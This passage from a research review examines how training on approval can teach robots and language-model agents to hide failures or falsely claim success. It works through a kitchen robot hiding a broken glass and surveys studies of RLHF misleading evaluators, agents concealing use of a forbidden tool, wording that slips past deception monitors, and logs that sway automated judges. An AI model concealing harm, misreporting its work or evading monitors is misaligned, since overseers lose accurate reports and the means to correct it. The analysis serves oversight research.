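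One reply is to count the report's text as part of the state, as Lang and colleagues do with log files. Discarding an error message is an action, but their model represents it by the resulting state, a failed installation with nothing in the log. Similarly, the kitchen could be in the state "glass broken, and the supervisor's screen shows 'The table is cleared.'" That state always produces the same observation, as the theorem requires.

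This reply works for the theorem, because the proof compares apparent and true values in the same way whether the observation came from a camera, a log or a sentence. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also drops the restriction, letting the observation depend on everything the agent did. In that version, a policy's evaluation error is its apparent value minus its true value. A worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error exceeds that of the truly best policy by at least the difference between their true values.

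But an agent can fake more in a report than in a log. In the log examples, Lang and colleagues assume that the supervisor considers only episodes that could have produced the log. This narrows the possibilities considerably, because the assistant can suppress an error message but can't produce a success message after a failure. A language model can write "Nothing broke" after any episode, so the sentence is informative only to the extent that the model is reliable. If a supervisor stops trusting reports that don't mention breakages and insists on an explicit statement, training might replace the omission with a false statement.

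### The broken glass in numbers

Suppose that the kitchen robot can clear the table carefully or fast. The numbers here are invented. Careful clearing never breaks anything and is worth 7. Fast clearing is worth 10 if nothing breaks, but in 20% of fast runs the robot breaks a glass, and the run is then worth −10. On average, fast clearing is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6

so the robot should be careful. The supervisor knows how long the job took, and can therefore tell a fast run from a careful one, but otherwise has only the report. After a fast run with the report "The table is cleared," the supervisor is 95% sure that nothing broke. The run then looks worth

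0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9

If the robot reports its breakages, the 20% of fast runs with a broken glass look worth −10 and the other 80% still look worth 9, so the average is 5.2.

| What the robot does | True average value | Average value to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Clears carefully | 7 | 7 |
| Clears fast and leaves out breakages | 6 | 9 |
| Clears fast and reports breakages | 6 | 5.2 |

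Training on approval would therefore favour a robot that clears quickly and doesn't report what it breaks. If the robot reported its breakages, the same training would favour careful clearing, which is the best choice. In a single comparison with β = 1, the supervisor would prefer a silent fast run to a careful one about 88% of the time.

If *q* is the supervisor's confidence that nothing broke, a silent fast run looks worth 20*q* − 10, which exceeds 7 once *q* is above 85%. The correct value of *q* is 80%, so overestimating it by just over five percentage points is enough to reward the wrong behaviour.

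This meets the definition of deceptive inflation. When a glass breaks, the silent run looks worth 9 but is worth −10, an overestimate of 19. This happens in 20% of fast runs, so the average overestimation error is 3.8. In the other 80%, the supervisor undervalues the run by 1, so the average underestimation error is 0.8. The difference between the two errors is 3, which equals the gap between the apparent value of 9 and the average true value of 6. With careful clearing, both errors are zero.

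A supervisor who knows the true breakage rate isn't misled on average. At 80% confidence, the supervisor values a silent fast run at 6, so careful clearing scores higher. The supervisor still overvalues every run with a broken glass by 16 and undervalues every other fast run by 4, but these errors cancel out over many runs. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a supervisor who knew the robot's exact policy and reasoned perfectly could give correct feedback on average without observing anything. They call this case unrealistic, with good reason. Someone would have to measure the breakage rate, and training keeps changing the robot. The 95% figure could have been accurate for an earlier, slower version.

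Even when the supervisor knows the rate, a robot that has broken a glass gets a reward of 6 for a silent report and −10 for an honest one. The silent report gets the higher reward whenever the supervisor has any confidence that nothing broke.

The effect of training on approval depends on which of the robot's models the developer trains. Suppose the report omits the crash only because the software never sends the sound to the VLM that writes it. Training the VLA on approval would then make the arm move faster and break more glasses, but it wouldn't change the reports. No part of the system would have learned to conceal anything. If the VLM does receive the sound and the developer trains it on approval too, the training can teach it to leave the crash out.

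Overjustification can happen in the same kitchen. Suppose engineers fix the fast method so that it never breaks anything and is always worth 10. The supervisor remembers the old breakages, so after a silent fast run, they are only 60% sure that nothing broke and value the run at 2. The robot could instead hold every glass up to the camera after the job, which proves that the glasses are intact but takes so long that the episode is worth only 7. Training would favour the display because the supervisor would value it at 7 rather than 2. The supervisor's underestimation error would fall from 8 to 0, but the household would have a slower robot for no benefit.

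### Experiments with language models

No published experiment seems to have trained a robot on approval of its written reports and then counted the accidents those reports left out. The closest evidence comes from language models that don't control robots.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. They didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

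| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model based on human judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model based on chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

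Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so the higher approval rates can't come from better answers. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model's faulty programs more often passed the tests evaluators wrote, and its code was harder to read.

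The programming result seems most relevant to robots. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset, as a stand-in for human approval. A supervisor who checks only the table and the dishwasher is also applying two simple tests.

These models were small even in 2024, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The study also measured wrong answers that people accepted as right, so it is evidence about false claims of success. It didn't test whether models leave out harm they caused.

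More recently, Li and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions using a search tool. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. The training reward depended only on the outcome. Before training, the models used the forbidden tool in less than 1% of cases. Afterwards, all three used it in at least 99.7% of cases. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from between 16% and 33% to zero.

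Concealment increased much less. After training, the agents used the forbidden tool and presented the result as an ordinary web search in 5% to 15% of cases, up from almost none. The reward ignored how the agents found their answers, so admitting to using the forbidden tool probably didn't lower it. In the kitchen, where an admission lowers approval, a robot would gain more from concealment.

Another of their tests resembles the broken glass more closely. The agent plays a professional who has made a mistake or pursued an improper goal that nobody else knows about, and a user asks about it. A reward model scores the reply, and GPT-5.6 Sol separately judges whether it is deceptive. Li and colleagues write that training on reward drives deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks, but their figures for this role-play don't support that. Deception rose from 88.3% to 93.4% for Google's Gemma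 3 4B, a change within the spread of the results. It fell from 80.9% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.0% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B. Training on approval can evidently also make a model more honest, perhaps when the reward model scores apologies higher than excuses.

Li and colleagues also tested monitors, which are models that read the full record of an episode and penalise the agent for deception. With a fixed monitor, two of the three agents still used the forbidden tool almost every time, and the third did so in 37% of cases. Deception fell at first, then rose as the agents found wording that the monitor missed. When the monitor kept learning too, use of the forbidden tool fell to zero for all three agents, and deception in the role-play fell to between 6% and 9%.

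This is encouraging, but the method depends on a complete written record. The monitor must quote the behaviour and the evidence for it, and software checks that the quoted words appear in the record. As with confessions, that check would be harder for a robot, because most of a robot's record isn't text.

*RLHS* (2025) argues that feedback can mislead when the supervisor has to predict consequences, as well as when information about the episode is missing. It proposes simulating what happens later before asking for a judgement. For the kitchen robot, the simulation could show someone reaching behind the counter the next day. If it included the broken glass, the supervisor would know about the injury when judging the clearing.

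### Modelling what the supervisor believes

As a remedy, Lang and colleagues propose working out what the supervisor believed and interpreting the approval accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates the idea with the simulated hand from 2017. If a supervisor approves because they think the hand is holding the ball, the approval is evidence that holding the ball is good. Training should then encourage holding the ball rather than placing the hand in front of it.

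In the kitchen, suppose the developer knows that the supervisor is 95% sure that nothing broke. Let *x* be the value of a fast run without a breakage and *y* the value of one with a breakage. The supervisor's judgement of a silent report then gives one equation:

0.95*x* + 0.05*y* = 9

The true values, *x* = 10 and *y* = −10, solve it. But so do *x* = 9 and *y* = 9, which would mean breaking a glass doesn't matter. So do *x* = 8 and *y* = 28, which would mean the robot should break as many glasses as possible. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the values that would leave all the supervisor's judgements the same, and more data of the same kind can't reduce it.

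A single honest report of a breakage would be enough to determine *x* and *y*. The supervisor would value that run at −10, so *y* = −10 and therefore *x* = 10. But approval training discourages such reports. Silent reports can also be enough if they leave the supervisor with different amounts of doubt. If the supervisor is 95% sure that nothing broke after one fast run and 80% sure after another, judgements of 9 and 6 determine both values. This works only if the developer knows both levels of confidence.

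Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four versions of their software examples, using a simulated supervisor whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy every time. With the remedy, training found the best policy in three of the four versions, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the feedback left some ambiguity. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. They also describe a case in which a value function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

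Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the supervisor's beliefs cause only small errors in the calculated values. Suppose the supervisor is 90% sure but the developer assumes 95%, and the developer knows from an honest report that *y* = −10. The supervisor would value the silent run at 8, and the developer would calculate *x* as about 8.9 instead of 10. The developer would still correctly rank fast clearing below careful clearing.

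Such a model is much harder to obtain for a real person, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible course of events in a kitchen. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, such as "the table is clear" or "something broke". The value of an episode is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the supervisor likes or dislikes it. If a fast clearing adds 10 and a breakage subtracts 20, a supervisor who sees a 5% chance of a breakage values the episode at 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, the same result as before.

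Features make the calculation manageable, but a developer still can't learn how much a supervisor minds something the supervisor never considers. If it never occurs to the supervisor that the robot might have scratched the floor, scratches can't affect the ratings. The ratings would be the same whether the supervisor would be furious about a scratch or wouldn't care.

Since nobody can list all the features a person uses, Lang and Forré relax the requirement that the developer's model match the supervisor's beliefs. The model only has to be flexible enough to represent every set of values and judgements that the true model allows. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large pre-trained models, which may already contain many of the concepts that people use. Li and colleagues object that belief models require someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't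 carry over to tasks in open-ended language. That is a strong objection to the original remedy. Lang and Forré's newer proposal is meant to avoid the need to specify beliefs by hand, but it is theoretical and has no experimental support yet.

Robots add a problem that even a perfect model of the supervisor wouldn't solve. The correction might establish that a broken glass is worth −10, but training can apply that value only to episodes in which the break was detected. Lang and colleagues assume that the learning agent observes the full state, which is reasonable for a software assistant that receives an error message and hides it, but not for a robot whose microphone was off when the glass fell.

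The remedy could therefore help against concealment but not against an honest misjudgement. To prevent misjudgements, a developer has to supply better evidence, as OpenAI did when it added white lines to the scene. Lang and colleagues also mention combining many quick judgements based on partial observation with a few more laborious ones based on full observation. For a robot, that would mean checking some episodes against the sensor record, which would also reduce the reward it could expect from not reporting a broken glass.

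## Do supervisors approve more when they read the robot's account?

Training on approval can reward a reassuring report only if the report sways whoever gives the approval. Researchers have tested this directly on automated judges and found that reports usually do sway them. The evidence on people is less direct, because most experiments measure how much people trust a robot after watching it fail, not whether a report can lead them to approve work with a hidden failure.

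### One extra sentence for an automated judge

Developers increasingly use vision-language models (VLMs) to grade videos of robots, because there are too many videos for people to watch. The grades can rank robots, filter training data or serve as the reward in training. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) measured how the grades change when the VLM also receives a sentence from the robot's log.

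They took 240 short video segments, 120 of each kind, from a dataset in which people had marked whether the robot was moving towards its goal or away from it. The judge received the task instruction and up to 12 frames, and had to decide whether the robot was making or losing progress. In some runs, the prompt also contained one invented log sentence. This was either a progress sentence, which stated that the robot was advancing the task, or a neutral sentence of about the same length, which described only how the camera had recorded the frames.

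A judge could get many of these segments right by guessing their timing, without following the movement, because 97 of the segments with real progress came from the start of an episode, compared with 3 of those with lost progress. Zhao and Yang therefore also showed each judge the frames in reverse order. A robot that drops a cup seems to pick it up when the video runs backwards, so a judge that follows the movement should reverse its verdict. Zhao and Yang counted only the segments that a judge got right in both directions.

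The table covers segments in which the robot was losing progress:

| Judge | Segments counted | Verdict changed to "gaining" with the progress sentence | Verdict changed with the neutral sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 16 | 7 | 9.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 74 | 17 | 3 | 18.9 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 32 | 0 | 35.2 points |

Repeating the question without a log changed five or six verdicts per judge, so the neutral sentence had little or no effect. The result for Gemini is the least secure, because its difference shrank to 1.8 points on the 56 segments that all three judges got right in both directions, compared with 16.1 for Qwen and 21.4 for GPT.

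False bad news had an even larger effect. When the robot was making progress, a statement that it was losing ground changed correct verdicts more often than the neutral sentence did, by 12.5 percentage points for Gemini, 38.0 for Qwen and 56.3 for GPT. The two sets of figures come from different segments, so they aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that a robot that mentions a setback could lose approval even when the video shows good work, and training would then tend to remove such mentions.

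Selected claims that the whole task was complete swayed Qwen strongly but had no detectable effect on Gemini.

Zhao and Yang don't know how often judges in actual use receive text from the robot. Only one of the robot judges they cite receives anything besides the instruction and the images, and that is text from a simulator. They mention an earlier study of video-generation agents in which a supportive log barely affected GPT and Claude judges on single clips, so the effect probably depends on the task as well as the model. The weakness matters to developers considering passing the robot's own narration to the judge. Even honest narration can mislead the judge, since a controller can log a successful grasp just before the object slips.

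### The cost of warning the judge

An obvious remedy is to tell the judge that the log may be wrong and that it should go by the frames. With this one-line warning, the progress sentence changed only 1 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts instead of 32. Zhao and Yang tested the other two judges with true logs as well as false ones. These figures cover all segments in which the robot was losing progress:

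| | Gemini, no warning | Gemini, warning | Qwen, no warning | Qwen, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with a false log | 73% | 91% | 58% | 81% |
| Change in correct verdicts from a true log, compared with a neutral sentence | +11.7 points | −1.7 points | +18.6 points | +12.5 points |

The warning protected both judges from false logs, but Gemini stopped benefiting from true ones, and Qwen lost about a third of the benefit.

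That may not matter in this experiment, because the logs only restated the answer the judge was supposed to give. Zhao and Yang acknowledge that they haven't shown that ignoring such logs loses information. A real log can contain facts that the images lack. In the kitchen, no camera covers the spot where the glass broke, so a log line such as "loud crash, 02:10" may be the only evidence the judge receives. A judge told to go by the frames might disregard it.

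Zhao and Yang also tried a less strict instruction, which told the judge to describe what visibly changed and then use the log only where it agreed with the images. With a false log, Gemini got 88% of the same segments right, and it kept 6.7 points of the benefit from true logs. Qwen got only 56% right, no better than without any instruction. Zhao and Yang mainly recommend withholding the log when the question is about what the frames show. Withholding it would make other kinds of questions harder to answer, such as whether something broke out of view.

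### When the judge reads the whole transcript

A judge that reads everything an agent did, instead of one line of log, should be harder to fool. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this with software agents instead of robots. It uses 9,876 recorded attempts by agents from eight model families at simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or issuing a refund. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct one, much as a robot simulator checks the world state.

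The agents failed in 1,730 attempts. Advani calls a failure a *false success* if the agent's closing message falsely claims success, for example by saying that a refund went through when it didn't. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. The rate varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

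In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can independently check whether a fix has worked, which might discourage false claims. If so, a robot might also make fewer false claims when someone is in the kitchen and can check its work. Advani calls this a hypothesis, because telecom had only 15 false successes and the tasks differ in other ways.

Five language models then judged whether the agents had completed their tasks. Advani scores each judge by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65 under any of the instructions. Even giving the judges the full task specification, which the agents didn't have, made no real difference.

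Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when it did not receive the agent's closing message, and 0.58 when it did. Four of the five judges did better without the message, though some of the gains were tiny. All five are fairly old models by now, and newer ones may well be harder to mislead.

The judges also rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. This is partly reasonable, since an admission is good evidence of failure, but the judges also gave false claims undeserved credit. If a developer used these ratings as a reward, an agent that admitted failure could receive less than one that failed the same task and claimed success.

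Much simpler software did better. Advani trained classifiers that use only the words and pairs of words in the text, and they scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't been trained on. The comparison isn't quite even, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples and the judges had none. Advani had also used the wording of the closing messages to label the false successes, so a classifier might simply have learned the labelling rule. That doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because a classifier trained on everything except the closing message did almost as well.

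The classifiers don't transfer easily to new work. Training on airline tasks and testing on retail tasks, or the reverse, lowered the score to 0.70 or less, and raising it back to between 0.79 and 0.83 took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts in roughly 20% to 25% of cases. A robot trained against such a classifier might therefore learn to change its wording before it learned to report truthfully.

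Advani reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of attempts for a person to review, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. About half of the classifier's flags are false alarms. Part of the gap between the two methods comes from their different test sets. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge couldn't catch much more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of attempts. AUROC scores don't depend on the proportion of false successes, so they are a safer basis for preferring the classifier.

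The results from a second set of tasks are weaker evidence than they seem. The judges received only a list of the agents' software commands and scored at most 0.54 at distinguishing false successes from admitted failures. But the agents had failed their tasks in both groups, so a judge that recognised every case as a failure would have had no reason to rank one group above the other and would also have scored about 0.5.

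### People who can check what they are told

People are harder to reassure when they can see what an explanation describes. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos of a simulated self-driving car that explained its actions aloud and on its dashboard. Each scene had three versions with identical, faultless driving. In the first, the car explained itself correctly, for example by saying it was braking for a pedestrian. In the second, it gave the wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, it also named the wrong action, such as merging right when it was slowing down.

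| | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Wrong explanations made people think less of the driving itself, although the driving never changed. The effect was larger when doing what the car announced would have caused a crash. Participants saw every scene in all three versions, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a single journey.

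Kaufman and colleagues also cite earlier research by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in an AI system's explanations and believe the system. A plausible reason for the difference is that anyone can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist. A supervisor who reads a robot's summary at the end of the day is more like the non-experts in the earlier research, because the supervisor has nothing in front of them to compare the summary with.

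People find less to object to in a vague explanation. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) took 39 people on three rides of about four minutes each in a driving simulator. On one ride, the car used only general words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which hid any recognition mistakes. On another, it used specific names and was wrong half the time. The car drove safely on all three rides.

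With the exact but often wrong explanations, passengers rated their anxiety at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.81 for the vague ones. They also felt more inclined to take over (3.87 compared with 2.79) and pressed a button to signal confusion or unease about twice as often. They felt less safe too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. On the remaining ride, the car gave exact explanations and got only one of 22 wrong. Anxiety was as low as with the vague explanations, so detail by itself evidently didn't bother people.

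This isn't a clean test of concealment, because Omeiza and colleagues didn't define the number of hidden mistakes on the vague ride. Their passengers also had no duty to supervise the car. Still, a developer who adjusted explanations to keep passengers calm would have a reason to give less detail as the car's perception got worse, which is when a supervisor most needs it.

### Admissions and excuses

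People tend to prefer a robot that admits its failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up. The robot then carried on without comment, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the mistake. Participants rated it higher on trust and intelligence when it made either kind of admission than when it stayed silent, especially after misplaced pieces and failed grasps. But both admissions included an apology, and the robot that named its mistake could also correct it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of honesty.

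A smaller online study suggests that people trust a robot more when it explains why it failed. Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, showed 20 people videos of a robot that couldn't pick up a container because its gripper was jammed. Average trust, on a seven-point scale, was 2.33 when the robot didn't acknowledge the failure, 2.73 when it said only that it couldn't pick up the container, and 3.82 when it added that its gripper was jammed. The difference between the first two scores wasn't statistically significant. Everyone saw the silent robot first, which may have affected its score.

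Participants in both experiments had just watched the failure, so silence could not hide it. If the kitchen robot doesn't mention the glass behind the counter, however, the supervisor sees a successful episode. People preferred candour in the experiments, but that preference may not hold when silence makes a failure look like a success.

A robot can also regain trust by blaming something else. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then explained why. Blaming outside factors restored the most trust, and attributing the failure to the robot's own integrity restored the least. An overview in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologizing and accepting blame can restore more trust than denial, and that denial can be worse than no attempt at repair. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a robot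 can blame an obstacle and still admit that something went wrong.

In the kitchen example, "A glass was standing too close to the edge" might win more approval than "My elbow hit a glass." Both reports could be true, but only the second would lead a developer to look at how the arm moves.

*User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023) summarises an earlier experiment in which a robot's justifications reduced the loss of trust only when its failure had minor consequences. According to *WSM-Aware HRI*, apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and a broken promise damages trust more than a simpler response would have.

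### Where the human evidence falls short

The experiments with automated judges vary only the text and measure how many verdicts change. Few of the experiments with people do anything comparable. They mostly collect ratings of trust or comfort, which don't show whether a person would have approved a particular episode. Several are small, and in nearly all of them the participants could see the failure.

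The closest evidence on human approval is still the RLHF experiment by Wen and colleagues, which involved text and code, not robots. None of this work measures how often people approve an episode when the report omits hidden damage.

Researchers could run such an experiment fairly easily. They could show supervisors the same robot episodes, some with a breakage off camera, and randomly vary whether supervisors received no report, a report that omitted the breakage, or one that mentioned it. For the episodes with a breakage, comparing approvals with no report and with the incomplete report would show how much the incomplete report falsely reassures supervisors. Comparing the two reports would show how much mentioning the breakage lowers approval.

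### Errors that people find because they have a report

Withholding reports from supervisors would also have a drawback, because a report can reveal mistakes that the robot can't detect itself. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* (Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues, 2024), 31 museum visitors arranged six objects on a set of shelves. A robot scanned the shelves, reported the objects' locations using speech, a picture on its tablet or both, and asked whether the report was correct. The errors were the robot's own rather than planted by the researchers, and most were omissions. Over 122 scans, it failed to detect an object 69 times.

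Each visitor used all three kinds of report, which gave 93 interactions. Visitors correctly found no error in 41 and correctly identified the errors in 31. In another 12, they complained about something other than the objects, such as poor speech recognition. The remaining 9 were misjudgements. Five of those came with speech alone, including one in which the spoken report left out three objects. There were too few cases to tell whether speech was worse.

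This is encouraging evidence that people can check a report for omissions, at least under good conditions. The visitors had put the objects on the shelves themselves and could still see them, so they knew what the report ought to contain. A supervisor who never knew about the glass on the counter wouldn't notice that a summary left it out.

Visitors' spoken answers to the robot were a less reliable guide to its errors than their questionnaires. In 7 of the 31 interactions in which a visitor correctly identified an error, the visitor told the robot that its report was right and noted the error only on the questionnaire afterwards. These visitors may have noticed the error late or not wanted to make a fuss. Either way, a robot that learned from the spoken answers would have counted a wrong report as approved.

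Reports can also help people repair a fault. One participant in Thierauf and colleagues' study said the robot might be easier to troubleshoot because it had named the jammed gripper. RONAR's narration helped people find recorded failures faster. When Zhao and Yang gave true logs to two models acting as automated judges, both models' verdicts improved.

These benefits are greatest when the supervisor can check the report. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressions after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. The paper recommends adding evidence, such as a photo of the workspace and a confidence score. For the kitchen robot, a photo of the cleared table would only confirm what the supervisor already believes, but photos of the counter before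 and after the job would show that the glass was missing.

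## Which errors and omissions can raw sensor data catch?

A robot's account of its actions can influence whoever judges them, so a supervisor needs evidence that doesn't come from the account. The sensor record provides it. In a claim check, the supervisor starts from the report and compares its claims with the record. In an omission check, the supervisor starts from the record and looks for events missing from the report. Most of the published measurements concern the claim check.

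### The claim check, step by step

Suppose the kitchen robot reports, "The table is cleared, the dishes are in the dishwasher, and everything went smoothly." A claim check has four steps:

1. *Split the report into statements that data could prove wrong.* "The table is cleared" becomes "No plate or cup is on the table at the end." "The dishes are in the dishwasher" becomes "Every plate and cup that was on the table at the start is in the rack at the end." "Everything went smoothly" is too vague to test, so it stays unchecked unless the robot can supply something more definite.
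2. *Choose the sensor and the moment for each statement.* The last camera image settles the first statement. The second also needs the first image, to count the dishes, and one from just before the dishwasher door closed, because a closed door hides the rack.
3. *Reach a verdict from the data alone.* The judge, who may be a person or a VLM, receives the images and a neutral question such as "What is on the table?" The judge doesn't receive the report, since a single line from the robot's log can change a verdict, as Zhao and Yang found. "The images don't show it" has to be an acceptable answer.
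4. *Compare the verdict with the report.* Each statement comes out as supported, contradicted or undetermined. An undetermined statement shouldn't pass just because nothing contradicts it.

Checking a statement against sensor data works when the statement is about a particular object at a particular moment. "Nothing broke" isn't tied to a moment, so to confirm it someone would have to search the whole record for breakages, which amounts to checking for omissions.

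### A fresh judge and automatic checks

In RUIBench, Bai and colleagues checked one claim, that the task was complete. A fresh instance of GPT-6 Astra, given only the task and the final images, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. In Codex's domino episode, for example, it judged the task a failure because the domino nearest the pendulum lay flat and left a gap in the chain.

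The judge also accepted nearly all the true claims, confirming 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much the judge would reduce the share of false claims. Of every 100 completion claims by Claude Code, 26 are false. The judge would reject about 18 of those and about 3 of the 74 true ones, so about 10% of the remaining claims would be false. For Codex, the share would fall from 21.8% to about 5%.

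The estimate is probably optimistic, because the rates of false claims come from all 30 tasks and the judge's results from only 23. Bai and colleagues left out T-shirt folding, because neither agent managed it, and six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image and on which the judge rejected many true completions. In one of these six, the robot has to replay a tune on a xylophone. A sound recording could show whether the tune was right, but the judge received only images.

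Their automatic checks are narrower, covering claims about single grasps and placements. The results matched human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases (97.3% for grasps and 80.0% for placements) and the simulator's record in 94.5% of 524 cases.

Grasps are probably easier to check than placements because the gripper's readings help show whether it is holding something. To check a placement, the software has to measure where the object ended up, and the measurements can be poor. On the real robot, two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by as much as 1.5 cm. In the T-shirt task, a misalignment of 2 cm covers only about eight pixels of the image. A supervisor who used this software to verify "The dishes are in the dishwasher" would be relying on the placement check, which is the weaker of the two.

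### Judging videos of other robots

RUIBench's judge was given simulated images of tasks whose outcome was visible at the end. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on much more varied material. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of which used real robots. Each model received the instruction and the video or images of an attempt, and had to decide whether the robot had succeeded. About three-quarters of the failures were unstaged.

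FailBench scores models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the percentage of successes a model recognises and the percentage of failures it recognises. A model that guesses, or always gives the same answer, scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. By the same calculation, GPT-6 Astra scores about 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's in RUIBench. Part of the gap may arise because GPT-6 Astra is newer than any model in FailBench, and the choice of tasks in RUIBench probably accounts for some of it too.

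Results depended on what a model had to detect. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on the deliberate errors in the RoboFAC collection, where a robot might miss an object or set it down in the wrong position. It scored 0.60 on the assembly of small parts, where no model did better and the average was 0.52, barely above chance. To judge whether a peg is fully in its hole, a model has to detect contact between two surfaces, and the evidence may cover only a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. A cup wedged against the dishwasher rack instead of standing in it poses much the same problem.

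Four of the collections also contain force or sound recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't give these to the models because current robot judges normally work from images, so their results don't show how much a force sensor would help detect a half-inserted peg, though it seems the obvious thing to try.

The models' mistakes also tended to favour the robot. In one of the real-arm episodes from REFLECT's RoboFail dataset, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl is empty in every later frame, but Google's Gemma-4-31B judged the attempt a success, and its reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also answered "success" for another attempt, in which grapes appear to be between the gripper's fingers from one camera but two other cameras show them still on the table.

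Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of such explanations and concluded that the model requires proof before it reports failure. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, the model's explanation mentioned doubt about whether the toy was inside, did not resolve it, and still reported success. They read only one model's explanations and followed no fixed procedure, so their conclusion is an impression rather than a measurement. It is still a good reason to let a judge answer that the images are inconclusive.

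A judge's verdict can also vary from run to run. Gemini 3 Flash detected 12 of RoboFail's 30 real-arm failures in the main test and 17 in a later run with settings meant to reduce randomness.

Several remedies helped little or not at all. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, and cost about three times as much. Models specially trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they were based on. RoboFAC's model labeled 58 of 60 attempts as failures, although half were successes. Its published accuracy of 80.6% came from a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so it did little better than labeling every attempt a failure.

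Cropping the images worked somewhat better. A first model received four frames and the instruction, and marked the part of the picture that would show whether the task had succeeded. The judge then received only that part. Gemini's average rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as cropping corrected 223 mistakes and introduced 160 new ones.

Cropping can hide accidents from a supervisor. In the kitchen, the marked area would include the table and the dishwasher but not the counter where the glass had stood. Cropping would therefore improve the check of the robot's claims but remove evidence needed to check for omissions.

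### Recognising lost progress

A judge that checks only the outcome can also miss errors made along the way. If the robot drops a plate, picks it up and puts it in the rack with a new crack, the final image may look perfect. To detect the drop, software has to track the task over time and recognise when its state gets worse.

*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this. A *process reward model* (PRM) estimates from video how close a robot is to completing its task at each moment, and developers normally use it as a training signal. The test set, from which Zhao and Yang later drew their video segments, contains 700 robot episodes in which people marked 2,244 intervals as progress gained or lost. Each model had to identify whether progress was gained or lost at each one-second step.

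| Judge | Gains recognised | Losses recognised | Verdicts of "loss" that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine, a PRM | 92% | 50% | 79% |
| RoboMeter, a PRM | 86% | 54% | 47% |
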